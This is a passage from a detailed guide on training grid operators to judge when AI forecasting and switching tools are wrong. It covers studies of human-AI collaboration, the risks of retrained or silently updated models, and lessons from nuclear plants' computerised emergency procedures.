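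In the grid example, the trainers look for hours when 200,000 customers had no power but there was no freezing rain. They find 12, all in a windstorm, and the forecast was too high in every one. The lesson should therefore be that the forecast runs too high during large outages, whatever the weather. The 28 hours are weaker evidence than 28 independent cases would be, because hours in the same storm resemble one another. If they came from four storms, they amount to something closer to four cases.

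*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) recommends that descriptions of an AI's weaknesses be simple, cover common or serious problems, and tell people when and how to override the AI. The records suggest that each customer without power reduces demand by about 4 kilowatts, so the trainers can write a first version of the rule: "When 200,000 or more customers are without power, subtract 400 MW from the forecast for every 100,000 of them."

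They test the rule on a storm from the following winter, which they had not used to write it:

| Hours since the storm began | Customers without power | Forecast | Forecast after applying the rule | Actual demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 250,000 | 9,600 MW | 8,600 MW | 8,700 MW |
| 6 | 300,000 | 9,300 MW | 8,100 MW | 8,250 MW |
| 10 | 300,000 | 8,300 MW | 7,100 MW | 8,200 MW |

The rule works well at first but makes the forecast much worse by the tenth hour. By then, the model's recent demand data already reflect the outages, so the rule subtracts them a second time. The trainers add a condition: "Apply this only while the forecast for the last hour was more than 300 MW too high." The new version starts to help an hour late, which is a smaller problem than an error of 1,100 MW. The trainers need a different storm to test the revised rule, because they used this one to revise it.

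Operators also need a test on cases they haven't seen. Trainers can again ask them to predict the forecast's errors from past conditions, as long as some of the hours have freezing rain but few outages and others come from late in a storm, when the forecast had recovered. An operator who expects an error in all of them has learned to distrust the forecast in bad weather instead of learning the rule. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) uses a similar exercise for time series forecasts, in which a judge studies predictions with known errors and then estimates the size of a new prediction's error. The judges are language models given the role of people with little background in statistics, so trainers can borrow the format, but the results aren't evidence of how operators would do.

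### Does teaching people where a model errs help?

A lesson can change how people use an AI without improving their decisions. A demanding test is whether a person and an AI together do better than either does alone, and often they don't. The review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes an analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments, in which the combination did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. In one decision task, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

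In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tested whether people could learn an AI's weak spots from a few examples. They recruited 150 online workers to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, with the option of letting an AI answer instead. The simulated AI was always right on some of the 11 topics and always wrong on the others. One group of 50 worked through nine teaching examples. After answering each question, they saw the right answer and the AI's answer, then two similar examples and some typical words from the topic. Then they wrote a rule about when to use the AI.

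In the test that followed, these 50 people scored 58.2 out of 100 for how closely their answers matched the correct ones, and another 50 who had no lessons scored 57.6. The comparison somewhat favored the untaught group, because they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it and the taught group could not. The taught group did better on the questions they answered themselves, but worse on those they left to the AI.

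Only 25 of the 50 taught participants wrote the right rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as "AI is good at people" when the AI was good at questions about musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. People with the right rules scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest. Part of that gap may exist because careful people are likely both to write better rules and to answer more questions correctly. Even people with the right rules often failed to follow them.

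In the 2023 experiments, Mozannar and colleagues therefore gave people the rules instead of asking them to write their own. In each lesson, participants judged an example and got feedback, then saw a written description of the group the example came from and how accurate people and the AI were on that group. They then repeated the lessons they had got wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in two tasks, spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs and answering multiple-choice exam questions. The last column is for people who had no lessons but saw an on-screen recommendation about when to use the AI.

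| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both, no lessons | Both, after lessons | Both, on-screen recommendations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 78.5 | 79.0 | 77.2 | 82.6 | 81.4 |
| Exam questions | 52.8 | 72.9 | 75.0 | 74.4 | 69.8 |

On the traffic lights, participants who had lessons were 5.4 points more accurate than those who used the AI without them, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Other participants practiced with feedback on examples chosen by a different program, without any description of the groups. They scored 80.4, not significantly better than participants who had no lessons. On the exam questions, lessons made no difference. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that this was because the AI was much better than the participants and its explanations often revealed its uncertainty.

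Cabrera and colleagues tested a simpler method, showing users a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". They recruited 225 online workers, 75 for each of three tasks. In each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 worked with a simulated AI, and 25 worked with the AI and a description of its weaknesses. The researchers told users that the AI was 90% accurate. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five in one group of cases where it was weak and one of five in another.

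The descriptions helped most in identifying birds. Without a description, people tended to accept the AI's mistakes about two similar woodpeckers, although people working alone could tell them apart. With a description, they corrected those mistakes and were more accurate overall than either the AI or people working alone. On satellite images, the descriptions did not significantly change overall accuracy, perhaps because people were right about 90% of the time without help.

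The third task was to spot fake hotel reviews. People with descriptions did better than people with no AI, but they still did worse than the AI alone and no better on the weak groups. Unaided people were right only 56% of the time, so their own judgment was a poor substitute when they were told that the AI was probably wrong. But there were only two possible answers, and the AI was wrong 80% of the time in the weaker group, so anyone who reversed its answer there would have been right 80% of the time. An instruction to do that might have helped more than an accuracy figure, just as "subtract 400 MW" is more useful than "unreliable in storms".

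Overall accuracy with descriptions did not differ significantly from accuracy with the AI alone in any of the three tasks. The descriptions also appeared beside the cases they applied to, so people did not have to remember them, whereas operators would have to after a course.

These few tasks suggest that lessons help when people can do better than the AI in its weak spots, as they could with the woodpeckers but not with the fake reviews. Operators in a storm can do better than the forecast because they know about the outages. On an ordinary evening they probably can't, and a lesson about small errors would only encourage them to interfere. All three studies tested online workers right after they received the information, so they don't show whether system operators would remember a rule until the next ice storm.

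Trainers can also teach machine-learning literacy, a general understanding of how learned models work and fail. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) studied such lessons, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites it as evidence that AI literacy is one of the factors that shape trust and reliance. A general lesson can explain why a model may fail in unfamiliar conditions, but operators need the tool's own records to know which conditions those are.

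### Failures that nobody has recorded

The most dangerous failures are the ones missing from the records, and a list of known weaknesses may make operators overconfident about everything that isn't on it. Teaching operators general warning signs can partly address this problem.

In another example with invented figures, a fault at 14:00 causes a brief dip in voltage, and several data centres switch to their own backup supply, which removes 1,500 megawatts of demand within seconds. The forecast for 15:00, made at 13:00, is 9,000 megawatts, but demand turns out to be 7,500. Once the model receives the lower readings, its forecast for 17:00 falls to 7,600. Then the data centres reconnect, and demand at 17:00 is 9,000 again. The forecast is 1,500 megawatts too high at 15:00 and 1,400 too low at 17:00.

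If the records contain no such event, the trainers can't have written a rule for it. An operator who applied the storm rule's logic, that the forecast is too high when customers disappear, would make the second error worse. But an operator could still have noticed three signs: the last forecast had missed by far more than usual, demand was unusually low for a working afternoon, and a large group of customers had done something the model has no input for. *Quality Without Usefulness* uses a similar check in another exercise, asking the judge whether a forecast's inputs look unusual and whether they fit the time of year.

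Operators who see such a sign know that the forecast is more likely to be wrong, but not whether it is too high or too low. They can phone the data centres to ask when they will reconnect, and keep enough generation available for both possibilities until they get an answer.

Warning signs also produce false alarms. Suppose operators investigate whenever the last forecast missed by more than 500 megawatts, which happens in 1% of ordinary hours. They would investigate needlessly about 84 times a year, or roughly once every four days. That is manageable if the check is a phone call. A threshold of 300 megawatts, which errors exceed about 10% of the time, would mean more than 800 checks a year, and operators would soon stop making them.

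Without a specific sign to look for, operators are likely to judge the forecast by whether it agrees with them. In three randomised experiments, Lu and Yin's *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* found that when people had little information about a model's accuracy, their reliance depended on how often it agreed with them on cases they felt sure about. Agreement is poor evidence of accuracy in an unfamiliar situation, because an experienced operator and a model trained on the same past summers may both wrongly expect an ordinary afternoon.

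There is little evidence that general lessons carry over to new failures. In the 2021 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, the nine teaching examples covered nine of the 11 topics. When taught participants let the AI answer, they scored 51 on the nine topics they had studied and 43 on the other two, but there were too few questions on those two to rule out chance. AutoCAMS students who had learned about one kind of failure were no better at catching another. Trainers can test whether lessons carry over by including in the drill a failure that no lesson has covered, such as the data-centre drop. If operators catch the storm error but miss the data-centre drop, they have learned the rule but not the general signs.

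## Keeping training current when a tool is retrained

Operator training covers the weak spots of one version of a tool. Retraining the tool usually raises its average accuracy, but it can also move the errors to cases that operators have learned to accept without checking. Operators can then make more mistakes than they did with the less accurate version.

### How a better version can produce worse decisions

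In this invented example, a tool recommends 1,000 breaker changes a year, 200 on windy days and 800 on calm ones. The old version is right 90% of the time, and 80 of its 100 errors fall on windy days. Operators have learned to check every windy-day recommendation and accept the rest. A check catches an error 90% of the time and never leads them to reject a correct recommendation.

The new version is right 93% of the time, but 60 of its 70 errors fall on calm days.

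| Version and habit | Windy-day errors | Calm-day errors | Recommendations checked | Wrong ones acted on | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, check windy days | 80 | 20 | 200 | 28 | 97.2% |
| New version, check windy days | 10 | 60 | 200 | 61 | 93.9% |
| New version, check calm days | 10 | 60 | 800 | 16 | 98.4% |

If nobody tells the operators about the retraining, they act on more than twice as many wrong recommendations as before. They also barely improve on the tool's accuracy, which would be 93% without them.

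Under the checking rule, p × d × L > C, retraining has reversed when operators should check. Suppose a wrong breaker change costs $4,000 and a check costs $200. Under the old version, a check was worth $1,440 on a windy day and $90 on a calm day, so operators should have checked only on windy days. Under the new version, a check is worth $180 on a windy day and $270 on a calm day, so they should now check only on calm days.

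Retraining the operators recovers only part of the cost added by the update. The combined cost of checks and errors was $152,000 a year with the old version. With the new version, it is $284,000 if operators keep their old habits and $224,000 if they learn the right ones. The old version's errors were cheaper to catch because most of them fell in a fifth of the recommendations. If each check cost $20, operators should check every recommendation under either version, and the new version would cost less overall. A utility should therefore compare these totals before installing the update, because keeping the old version may be the better choice.

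### Measuring compatibility

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced the idea of an update's compatibility with its users' experience. Their score takes the cases the old version got right and asks what share of them the new version also gets right:

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version got right)

If 50 of the new version's 70 errors are on recommendations that the old version got right, the score is 850 ÷ 900, or 94.4%. The update corrected 80 old errors and introduced 50 new ones.

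Bansal and colleagues also tested how incompatible updates affect people who rely on a model. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) reports that in these tests, decisions became significantly worse when the new version erred where users expected it to be right. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) adds that performance eventually returned to its earlier level as people learned the new pattern. Grid operators would probably recover more slowly because they would notice fewer errors to learn from. The 60 calm-day errors in the example come to 12 a year for each of five crews, and an operator who accepts a wrong recommendation may never find out.

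Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. Their remedy is to add a training penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. Engineers set the penalty's strength with a weight, λ. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) points out that a larger λ makes the update more compatible but probably less accurate, because it pushes the new model to imitate the old one. A utility can weigh that lost accuracy against the cost of retraining every crew.

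The compatibility score doesn't show under which conditions the new errors occur. In the example, all 50 occur on calm days. If they had all occurred on windy days, the update would still be 93% accurate and have a compatibility of 94.4%, but operators with their old habits would catch most of the new errors and act on only 16 wrong recommendations rather than 61.

### People rarely notice that a model has changed

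Operators who noticed a change in a tool could adjust without a course, but people seem to be poor at noticing. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 online participants to match American Civil War portraits using face-recognition software. Each participant did eight searches and, from the second on, judged whether the model had changed since the previous search. They were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where there was one and in 62% of the cases where there wasn't.

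The old model returned 378 results per search on average and the new one 20, and participants could see the counts. But the portrait also changed with nearly every search, so participants had to work out whether a difference came from the model or the photograph. Operators have the same difficulty because the grid changes from day to day, though they have far longer to learn how a tool behaves.

Telling people only that there is a new version doesn't solve the problem. In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues had ten regular users of a portrait-matching website switch between the two models for two weeks and keep diaries. The users formed conflicting theories. Some thought the new model matched facial features better, while another trusted the old one to consider more of them. One thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time. Crews who hear only "the forecast was updated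 on Tuesday" may invent similar theories and pass them on at shift changes.

Operators' opinions of the new version are also a poor guide to whether they use it well. Wang and Yin kept a model's recommendations the same across an update and changed only the explanations. Participants noticed, but the study found no reliable change in how often they followed the advice. When they knew something about the subject, their stated trust rose or fell with how well the new explanations matched their existing beliefs. A forecast that starts listing more sensible-looking reasons may therefore please operators without being any more accurate.

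### Classifying the change

Engineers can begin by sorting each update into one of four kinds, which helps trainers see which lessons may be out of date.

| Change | Example | What operators may now get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data refresh | Engineers retrain the demand forecast with last winter's data | Where the errors fall and how large they are |
| New input | The forecast now receives the number of customers without power | Corrections they make for the missing information |
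| New architecture | A neural network replaces a model built from decision trees | What the forecast does beyond the range of its training data |
| Changed threshold | The program now flags a bus at 40% estimated risk instead of 60% | How much an alarm, or the lack of one, tells them |

When a retrained tool gains a new input, a rule that used to help operators can start to cause errors. Under the storm rule from the earlier lesson, operators subtract 400 megawatts from the forecast for every 100,000 customers without power. If the new version already allows for outages, an operator who applies the rule with 300,000 customers out will lower a good forecast by 1,200 megawatts. The rule's condition that the last forecast must have been too high guards against this, but only if the operator remembers it.

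When only the alarm threshold changes, the model's risk estimates stay the same, so engineers can calculate exactly how the new threshold would have affected past cases. They apply it to last year's estimates and count the extra alarms and the missed problems it would have caught.

The type of update does not reliably predict how much a model will change. Hatherley notes that adding training data sometimes lowers a model's accuracy, and that even training on the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. A routine data refresh therefore needs the same comparison as a new architecture does.

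### Comparing errors by region

To compare the two versions, engineers run both on the same past cases and split the results by the conditions in the existing operating-envelope lesson. For a forecast, they must first decide what counts as right, such as an error under 300 megawatts. In each condition, they count the cases that only the old version got right and the cases that only the new one got right. Trainers then mark the conditions in which operators don't check. New errors in those conditions, such as the 50 on calm days, are the most dangerous.

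Neither version should have trained on the test cases. This is hard to ensure for storms because engineers usually retrain a model to include the latest data, so the new version may have trained on last winter's ice storm. Engineers can retrain a copy without that storm and test the copy on it, which shows how well the method handles storms, though not exactly how the installed version will. They can also run the new version in the background for some weeks and log its output without displaying it. This tests it well on ordinary days but is unlikely to include an ice storm. If the new version is untested in some condition, trainers should tell operators so, and operators should check its advisories in that condition even if they had good reason to trust the old version.

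### Choosing a notice, a briefing or a simulator session

A written notice is enough when the comparison shows no change in what operators should do. The notice should name the rules that still hold. In the breaker example, a notice that accuracy had risen from 90% to 93% would be true but harmful, because it would encourage operators to check less.

When a rule changes but operators already know how to carry out the new one, as when the storm rule is dropped, trainers can hold a short briefing. A simulator session is worthwhile when operators have to start checking something they are used to accepting, as on calm days. AutoCAMS students often followed wrong diagnoses despite a warning, so a briefing is unlikely to break a habit that has worked well for two years.

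The choice of examples matters in a briefing. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) reports an experiment in which 280 online participants corrected a software agent playing a simple grid game. After each of five rounds, the agent received an update that could make it better or worse. Most participants then watched the old and new agents side by side and chose one. Everyone who made this choice had been told that updates could do harm. Those who saw both agents play the board they had just corrected recognised 42.0% of the harmful updates, while those who saw the board on which the agents' scores differed most recognised 72.7%.

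The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so a feedback form after a briefing won't show whether it worked. The participants were non-experts choosing between versions, whereas operators have to learn to use the one they are given. Still, the result suggests that trainers should show operators the past hours when the old and new versions disagreed most, along with what actually happened. Such hours may be rare or may all favour one version, so trainers also need to say how common each kind of case is.

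### Crews who meet the new version on different days

Control rooms run around the clock, so some operators return from several days off to find the tool has been updated. With five crews taking turns to train for a week each, the last crew is briefed on an update in the fifth week. If engineers retrain the tool every month, the next version arrives before that crew has finished learning about this one.

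Utilities can avoid this by saving up the updates that need a simulator session and installing them two or three times a year, well before the storm season. The old version stays in use until the last crew has trained. If the old version is failing too badly to wait, the utility can install the new one early and have a supervisor brief each crew before it takes over the desk. PER-005-2 sets deadlines for training after a task changes, but they don't indicate how soon operators need to know about a new version.

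The screen should show the version and its installation date beside the advisory. Otherwise an operator may write "forecast running high" in the shift log about one version, and a colleague may act on the note while using another. Two control rooms can also have different versions of the same product. Hatherley describes how copies of a tool start giving different answers to the same inputs when each site retrains its copy on its own data. A utility and its reliability coordinator could therefore get different predictions for the same hour although neither tool has malfunctioned.

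### Updates that vendors don't announce

A utility can't train operators for an update it doesn't know about, which is a particular risk with assistants built on another company's language model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell online access to their models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a name that customers could use to stay on one version. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in its published safety tests. DeepSeek had kept the name "deepseek-chat" continuously available since May 2024 while moving it through several versions.

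A vendor can also change an assistant's behaviour without modifying the model, for example by revising its standing instructions or how it searches documents. A control-room assistant could then answer the same question by quoting a different procedure.

Abraham and Bucknall relied on public documents and ordinary access, so a utility with a negotiated contract may know more. The contract could guarantee a fixed version, notice of every change, and the right to keep the old version until all crews have trained on the new one. It should also allow the utility to test the product, since six of the nine companies had terms that might discourage outside testing.

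Even with such a contract, a utility should test the assistant every week on the same set of questions with known answers. Language models can answer the same question differently on different days without any update, so staff first need to repeat the test several times to learn the normal variation. A shift larger than that is a reason to call the vendor and warn the crews. Abraham and Bucknall similarly propose that a measurable drift in behaviour, a new capability, or a changed component should trigger disclosure.

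### Tools that learn continuously

Some tools have no separate versions because new data keeps changing the model during use. Hatherley considers "update cards", short notes telling users what has changed, but doubts that developers could keep producing them for a system that changes every other day. The cards could also overload users.

A utility can let such a model learn in the background and release a tested copy to the control room on fixed dates. The copy will be somewhat out of date, but trainers will be able to describe it. If the utility shows operators the live model instead, the lessons most likely to stay accurate are about which inputs it receives and which general signs suggest trouble.

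A forecasting model that takes in the last hour's demand gets new inputs every hour, but its weights stay the same until engineers retrain it. It is not learning continuously in this sense, so lessons about its errors remain valid until then.

### Watching what operators do afterwards

After an update, utilities can log how often operators accept or override the tool's advice, but the overall rate can be misleading. In the breaker example, operators rejected 72 of 1,000 recommendations under the old version. If they keep their old habits, they will reject only 9 of 1,000 under the new one. A manager might expect that drop from a better tool, but operators would be acting on 61 wrong recommendations instead of 28.

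Calculating separate rates for each condition reveals the problem. Operators who check calm-day recommendations should reject about 54 of the 800 they receive in a year, or four or five in the first month. If they reject none, the training probably hasn't changed what they do. If they reject 150 in a year, at least 90 of those recommendations were sound, because the tool makes 60 errors a year on calm days.

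Engineers also need to review some of the recommendations that operators accepted, because an override log doesn't include errors that nobody caught. If the tool is performing as it did in the comparison, about 15 of 200 randomly sampled calm-day recommendations, accepted or not, should be wrong. If engineers find 30, the tool is doing worse, and trainers need to revise the lesson.

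## How nuclear plants train operators to check automated procedures and advice

US nuclear plants have to revise operator training when the plant or its procedures change, so trainers should hear about new software before any shift has to use it. Nuclear operators also have decades of experience with on-screen procedures that show a crew what to do next in an emergency, which is a demanding kind of automated advice. Researchers have tested these procedures with reactor operators in simulators, but most of the tests measured how closely operators followed the software, and few measured whether they noticed when it was wrong.

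### How the training rule came about

In 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators thought the valve had closed because its indicator light had gone out, but the light showed the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. They cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

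The industry then rewrote its emergency procedures. According to the NRC's *Computer-Based Procedure Systems* (2000), the new ones let crews keep a plant safe by responding to its symptoms, without first having to diagnose the cause. (The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, licenses US nuclear plants and their operators. Brookhaven National Laboratory led this review for it.)

Training rules took longer, although Congress directed the NRC to act on training in the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982. The agency's staff planned a regulation in February 1984, but the industry wanted to regulate itself, and the commissioners voted 3–2 for a policy statement instead, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Worker Training*. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, took on accrediting training programs and had set up a national academy for this by September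 1985, according to a history published by the NRC. In 1993, the NRC's *Training and Qualification of Nuclear Power Plant Personnel* made the systematic approach to training (SAT) compulsory for plant staff, citing the 1982 Act.

The NRC rule, section 50.120 of the federal regulations on nuclear energy, requires plants to derive their training from SAT and to revise it to reflect industry experience and changes to the facility and its procedures. A separate regulation, *Operators' Licenses*, defines SAT. SAT's five elements cover the same ground as the method grid companies use, but they split evaluation in two. Plants have to test whether trainees have mastered the objectives, and later revise the training according to how those trainees perform on the job. A newer part of the Code of Federal Regulations, for commercial nuclear plants, repeats the definition.

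Operators take a written licensing exam that draws on 14 subjects, one of which covers control and safety systems, including their failure modes and their automatic and manual features. They then requalify in cycles of no more than two years and take an operating test every year. The regulation lists 27 operations and faults to practise where they apply to the plant, 12 of them every year and the other 15 every two years. Those 15 include a malfunction of an automatic control system, the loss of a channel in the protection system, and a failure of the nuclear instruments.

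The NRC can approve a program built using SAT in place of this list, so a plant's own job analysis may decide how often operators practise with failed automation. The list also covers only plant operations and equipment faults, with no case in which working software gives the crew a plausible but wrong instruction.

The NRC's *Training Review Criteria and Procedures*, a draft published for comment in July 2026, describes how the agency's staff would judge a plant's analysis of operators' tasks. When a plant modifies equipment that operators use, trainers compare the change with the approved task list, look for new tasks, and work out whether existing tasks now need different knowledge. In one of the draft's examples, a plant passes the checklist because it documented its job analysis, but fails on quality because it wrongly marked a necessary task as needing no training. A grid company would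 make the same mistake if its task list left out deciding whether a predicted overload is real.

Inspectors can also pick one task and follow it from the job analysis through the lessons and tests to later revisions. The draft is nonbinding guidance. The NRC accepts accreditation by INPO's board as sufficient for today's large reactors.

### Approving a step instead of working it out

When a crew uses a paper procedure, a senior operator reads out a step, asks a colleague at the control board for the reading, and decides whether the plant meets the step's condition. A computer-based procedure can fetch the reading, make the comparison, mark the step as satisfied and display the next one, so the senior operator may only have to approve each step.

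Some conditions are hard to turn into a calculation. The NRC review gives the example of a step that begins "If pressure is decreasing". Suppose five readings taken a minute apart are 152, 151, 152, 150 and 151 bar (invented figures). An experienced operator would probably call that steady, but a program that compares the last reading with the first would find a fall of 1 bar and send the crew to the steps for a leak. The screen would look much as it does during a real leak, so an operator who approved the step from the screen alone would be confirming an error.

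The software may also lack information that the operators have. French safety assessors found that on-screen procedures could treat a component as available when it was not, because operators had to enter some facts by hand. They also found that after a crew overrode the software, its information about the plant began to differ from the crew's, and the crew could find its later guidance hard to interpret. A grid operator who rejects a breaker change because the tool has an old limit for Line C would face a similar difficulty, since the tool would keep using that limit in its next recommendations. A drill should therefore continue after the operator rejects the bad advice.

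On-screen procedures also change how a crew works together. Roth and O'Hara (1998), whose study the NRC review summarises, watched crews train with a new system at a plant that was replacing its computers. The senior operators could handle a procedure almost alone and no longer needed to ask for readings. Their colleagues at the control board had more time to watch the plant for themselves, which gave the crew a second view of it. But they also wanted to know how far the procedure had progressed, which they used to learn from conversation that had now largely disappeared.

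### What happened in the simulators

Three experiments tested on-screen emergency procedures against paper ones in enough detail for a side-by-side comparison. Spurgin and colleagues (1990) ran theirs at the Kuosheng plant in Taiwan, Nelson and colleagues (1990) at the Halden research reactor in Norway, and Converse (1995) at a scaled-down reactor facility at North Carolina State University. The table gives the results as reported in the NRC review.

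| Experiment | Participants | Speed with the on-screen procedure | Errors with the on-screen procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuosheng | 6 crews in one phase, 12 in another | Faster in 16 of 18 responses, with about 75% less time overall | About half as many |
| Halden | 14 reactor operators | Slower to find the right procedure, and no faster to carry it out | Slightly more, a difference that could be chance |
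| North Carolina | 16 licensed operators, in pairs | Slower to respond in accidents, but no clear difference in time to finish | A quarter as many in a coolant leak, no clear difference in a steam generator tube rupture |

At Kuosheng, crews using paper flowcharts failed to correct 65% of their errors, compared with 27% for crews using the software. Spurgin and colleagues reported how long the water level was below the top of the fuel for only one accident, in which it was 325 seconds with paper and 92.5 seconds with the software.

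These are large differences, but the experiment's design gave the software an advantage. The experimenters told the crews with software to follow it word for word and gave the crews with flowcharts no such instruction. They counted every departure from the software's path as an error for both groups. The crews also had little experience with either kind of procedure, and one crew that studied the flowcharts beforehand responded about as fast as the crews with the software. Smaller studies in Korea and Japan also favoured on-screen procedures, but the published accounts were too brief for the NRC's reviewers to judge.

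How these experiments counted errors matters most for calibrated reliance. If the software had directed a crew to the wrong branch and the crew had refused, Spurgin and colleagues' method would have recorded an error by the crew. Converse also counted departures from a set sequence, so even reading ahead could count as an error. These experiments therefore indicate how well software helps people follow a correct procedure, but not how well people catch an incorrect one.

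One explanation for the slower performance in the Halden result is that operators spent time double-checking the software because they had not yet learned to trust it. The result may therefore show that catching errors takes time. A manager who judged the system by speed alone would have been pleased to see that checking stop.

Blackman and Nelson (1988) evaluated a computerised procedure for a reactor's low-pressure injection system and found that operators tended to believe it even when it was wrong. When the software also selected the procedure, operators reported that they thought less and just turned switches. Some kept trying to carry out a recommendation after equipment failures had made it impossible. In a flight simulation of electronic checklists, crews discussed less information as the checklist became more automated, and pilots with paper checklists were less likely to shut down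 an engine unnecessarily.

The crews that Roth and O'Hara watched did better. They trusted the software's logic and did not reread every substep, but they compared its conclusions with the alarms and indicators on the control board. When the software occasionally took them to the wrong place, they usually noticed and recovered quickly. However, the events were fairly simple, and the crews had all learned on paper procedures, which taught them the purpose of each step. Roth and O'Hara doubted whether crews who had used only the software would notice as much. Grid trainers face the same question about new operators who have never relieved an overload without a tool.

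### What the NRC asks plants to teach

The NRC review based its training guidance on these findings. Operators should learn the software's functions and limits, including that its assessment of the plant can be wrong. They should practise with partial as well as complete failures, learn when to override the software's advice, and learn to switch to paper procedures when the software fails and back when it is working. Before a plant installs the system, tests should show that operators can detect its errors.

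Switching to paper can be hard well into an emergency, when a crew may have several procedures open, many steps finished, and others that the software is monitoring in the background. If the screens fail, the crew has to reconstruct all of this from memory. The NRC's reviewers suggested having the software print a status sheet every minute, so that the crew could continue from the latest one. The crews in Roth and O'Hara's study had no trouble switching, but the failures came early in the procedure, when there was little to reconstruct, so a useful drill would cut off the software late in the procedure.

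At the Kuosheng nuclear plant, instructors first used the software themselves to track how crews responded to simulated accidents. Crews then used it to study response strategies, and later as an aid during the simulated accidents. This gave staff time to check the software, and they also found several errors in the paper procedures. A utility could introduce a switching tool in the same order, with trainers comparing the tool's advice with crews' decisions before any crew sees that advice.

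The NRC has also tried to keep operators involved through control room design. Its *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms* (2008) advises reviewers that software may recommend a procedure but should not select or start one. Automated sequences should pause at "hold points", such as steps that need a decision or a colleague's check, or that could put safety at risk. The software should also warn operators when it cannot validate the data on the screen. This warning would help with a failed sensor, but not with an outdated limit that looks valid.

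Applicants have had to consider losing the software since at least 1994, when the NRC first asked them, in its review model, to justify using on-screen procedures instead of paper and to analyse what crews would do if those procedures were unavailable. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) updated that model, which NRC staff use to review how well a plant's design accounts for the people who will run it.

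The regulator's recent work covers AI only briefly. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, published in December 2025, mentions neural networks as a possible control method and warns that intelligent agents, among other digital tools, can make it harder for staff to see what the plant is doing. It concludes that staff must be able to detect when a digital system has failed and switch to a backup. But much of the report dates from a 2010 draft, and it concerns systems that have lost some or all of their function. A machine-learning model can produce a badly wrong forecast in an ice storm without having lost any function, so a crew trained only to spot degraded equipment might have no reason to doubt the forecast.

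The 2026 draft on training would still apply if a plant gave its operators an AI tool that changed how they did a task, because trainers would have to analyse the task again. Looking further ahead, Halden researchers Fernandes, Bisio and Bye discuss the safety problems of "adaptive" computerised procedures, which they describe as a shift away from manual operation, in *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (2024).

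### Human performance tools on one switching recommendation

Nuclear plants also teach human performance tools, which are habits for preventing errors in almost any task. Six common ones are self-checking, a questioning attitude, peer checking, independent verification, three-way communication, and stopping when unsure. Grid operators can use all of them, but the tools work much better against slips than against bad advice.

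In the earlier drill, the tool wrongly recommends opening a breaker, here numbered 14, to protect Line A. If Line B then failed, Line C would carry 260 megawatts. The tool still uses a limit of 300 megawatts for Line C, but the limit is now 240. The operator could make a slip and open breaker 41 instead, or could open breaker 14 as recommended, which would overload Line C if Line B failed.

**Self-checking** means pausing before an action, comparing the intended action with the equipment, acting, and then confirming the result. An operator who reads the on-screen label before clicking is likely to notice if it says 41 instead of 14. But if the tool wrongly recommends breaker 14, the label will match the recommendation. If the operator then checks the result only on the tool's screen, the screen will show 260 on Line C against a limit of 300, which appears safe. To catch the bad advice, the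 operator has to consult the day's list of changed limits. Even then, the operator may look at the new limit of 240 and not take it in, as some AutoCAMS students did with contradictory readings.

**A questioning attitude** means looking for reasons why a plan might be wrong before accepting it. This habit could lead the operator to check the list of changed limits, but nothing on the screen looks odd enough to prompt that check. A general instruction to be sceptical is much like the warnings given to the AutoCAMS students, many of whom still followed wrong diagnoses. Trainers can make the habit more useful by giving operators a specific question, such as "What has changed today that the tool may not know about?" An operator who asks this before accepting each switching recommendation will look at the list even when everything seems normal.

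In **peer checking**, a colleague checks an action before the operator takes it. The colleague is well placed to see the operator's cursor on breaker 41, but whether they catch a wrong recommendation depends on where they look. Suppose 10 recommendations in a year are wrong. Six conflict with something on the tool's own screen, and four conflict only with the list of changed limits. Each person notices 70% of the errors visible in whatever they examine.

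| Who checks, and where | Wrong recommendations caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Operator alone, at the tool's screen | 4.2 |
| Operator and peer, both at the tool's screen | 5.5 |
| Operator at the screen, peer at the list of changed limits | 7.0 |

A second person looking at the same screen can catch only the errors that the first person missed there, and neither can see the four errors about limits. The middle figure is probably also too high, because it assumes that the operator doesn't influence the peer's judgment. A peer who is asked "The tool says open 14, can you check it?" already knows what answer the operator expects. "What is Line C's limit today?" is a better question because the peer can answer it without knowing what the tool recommended.

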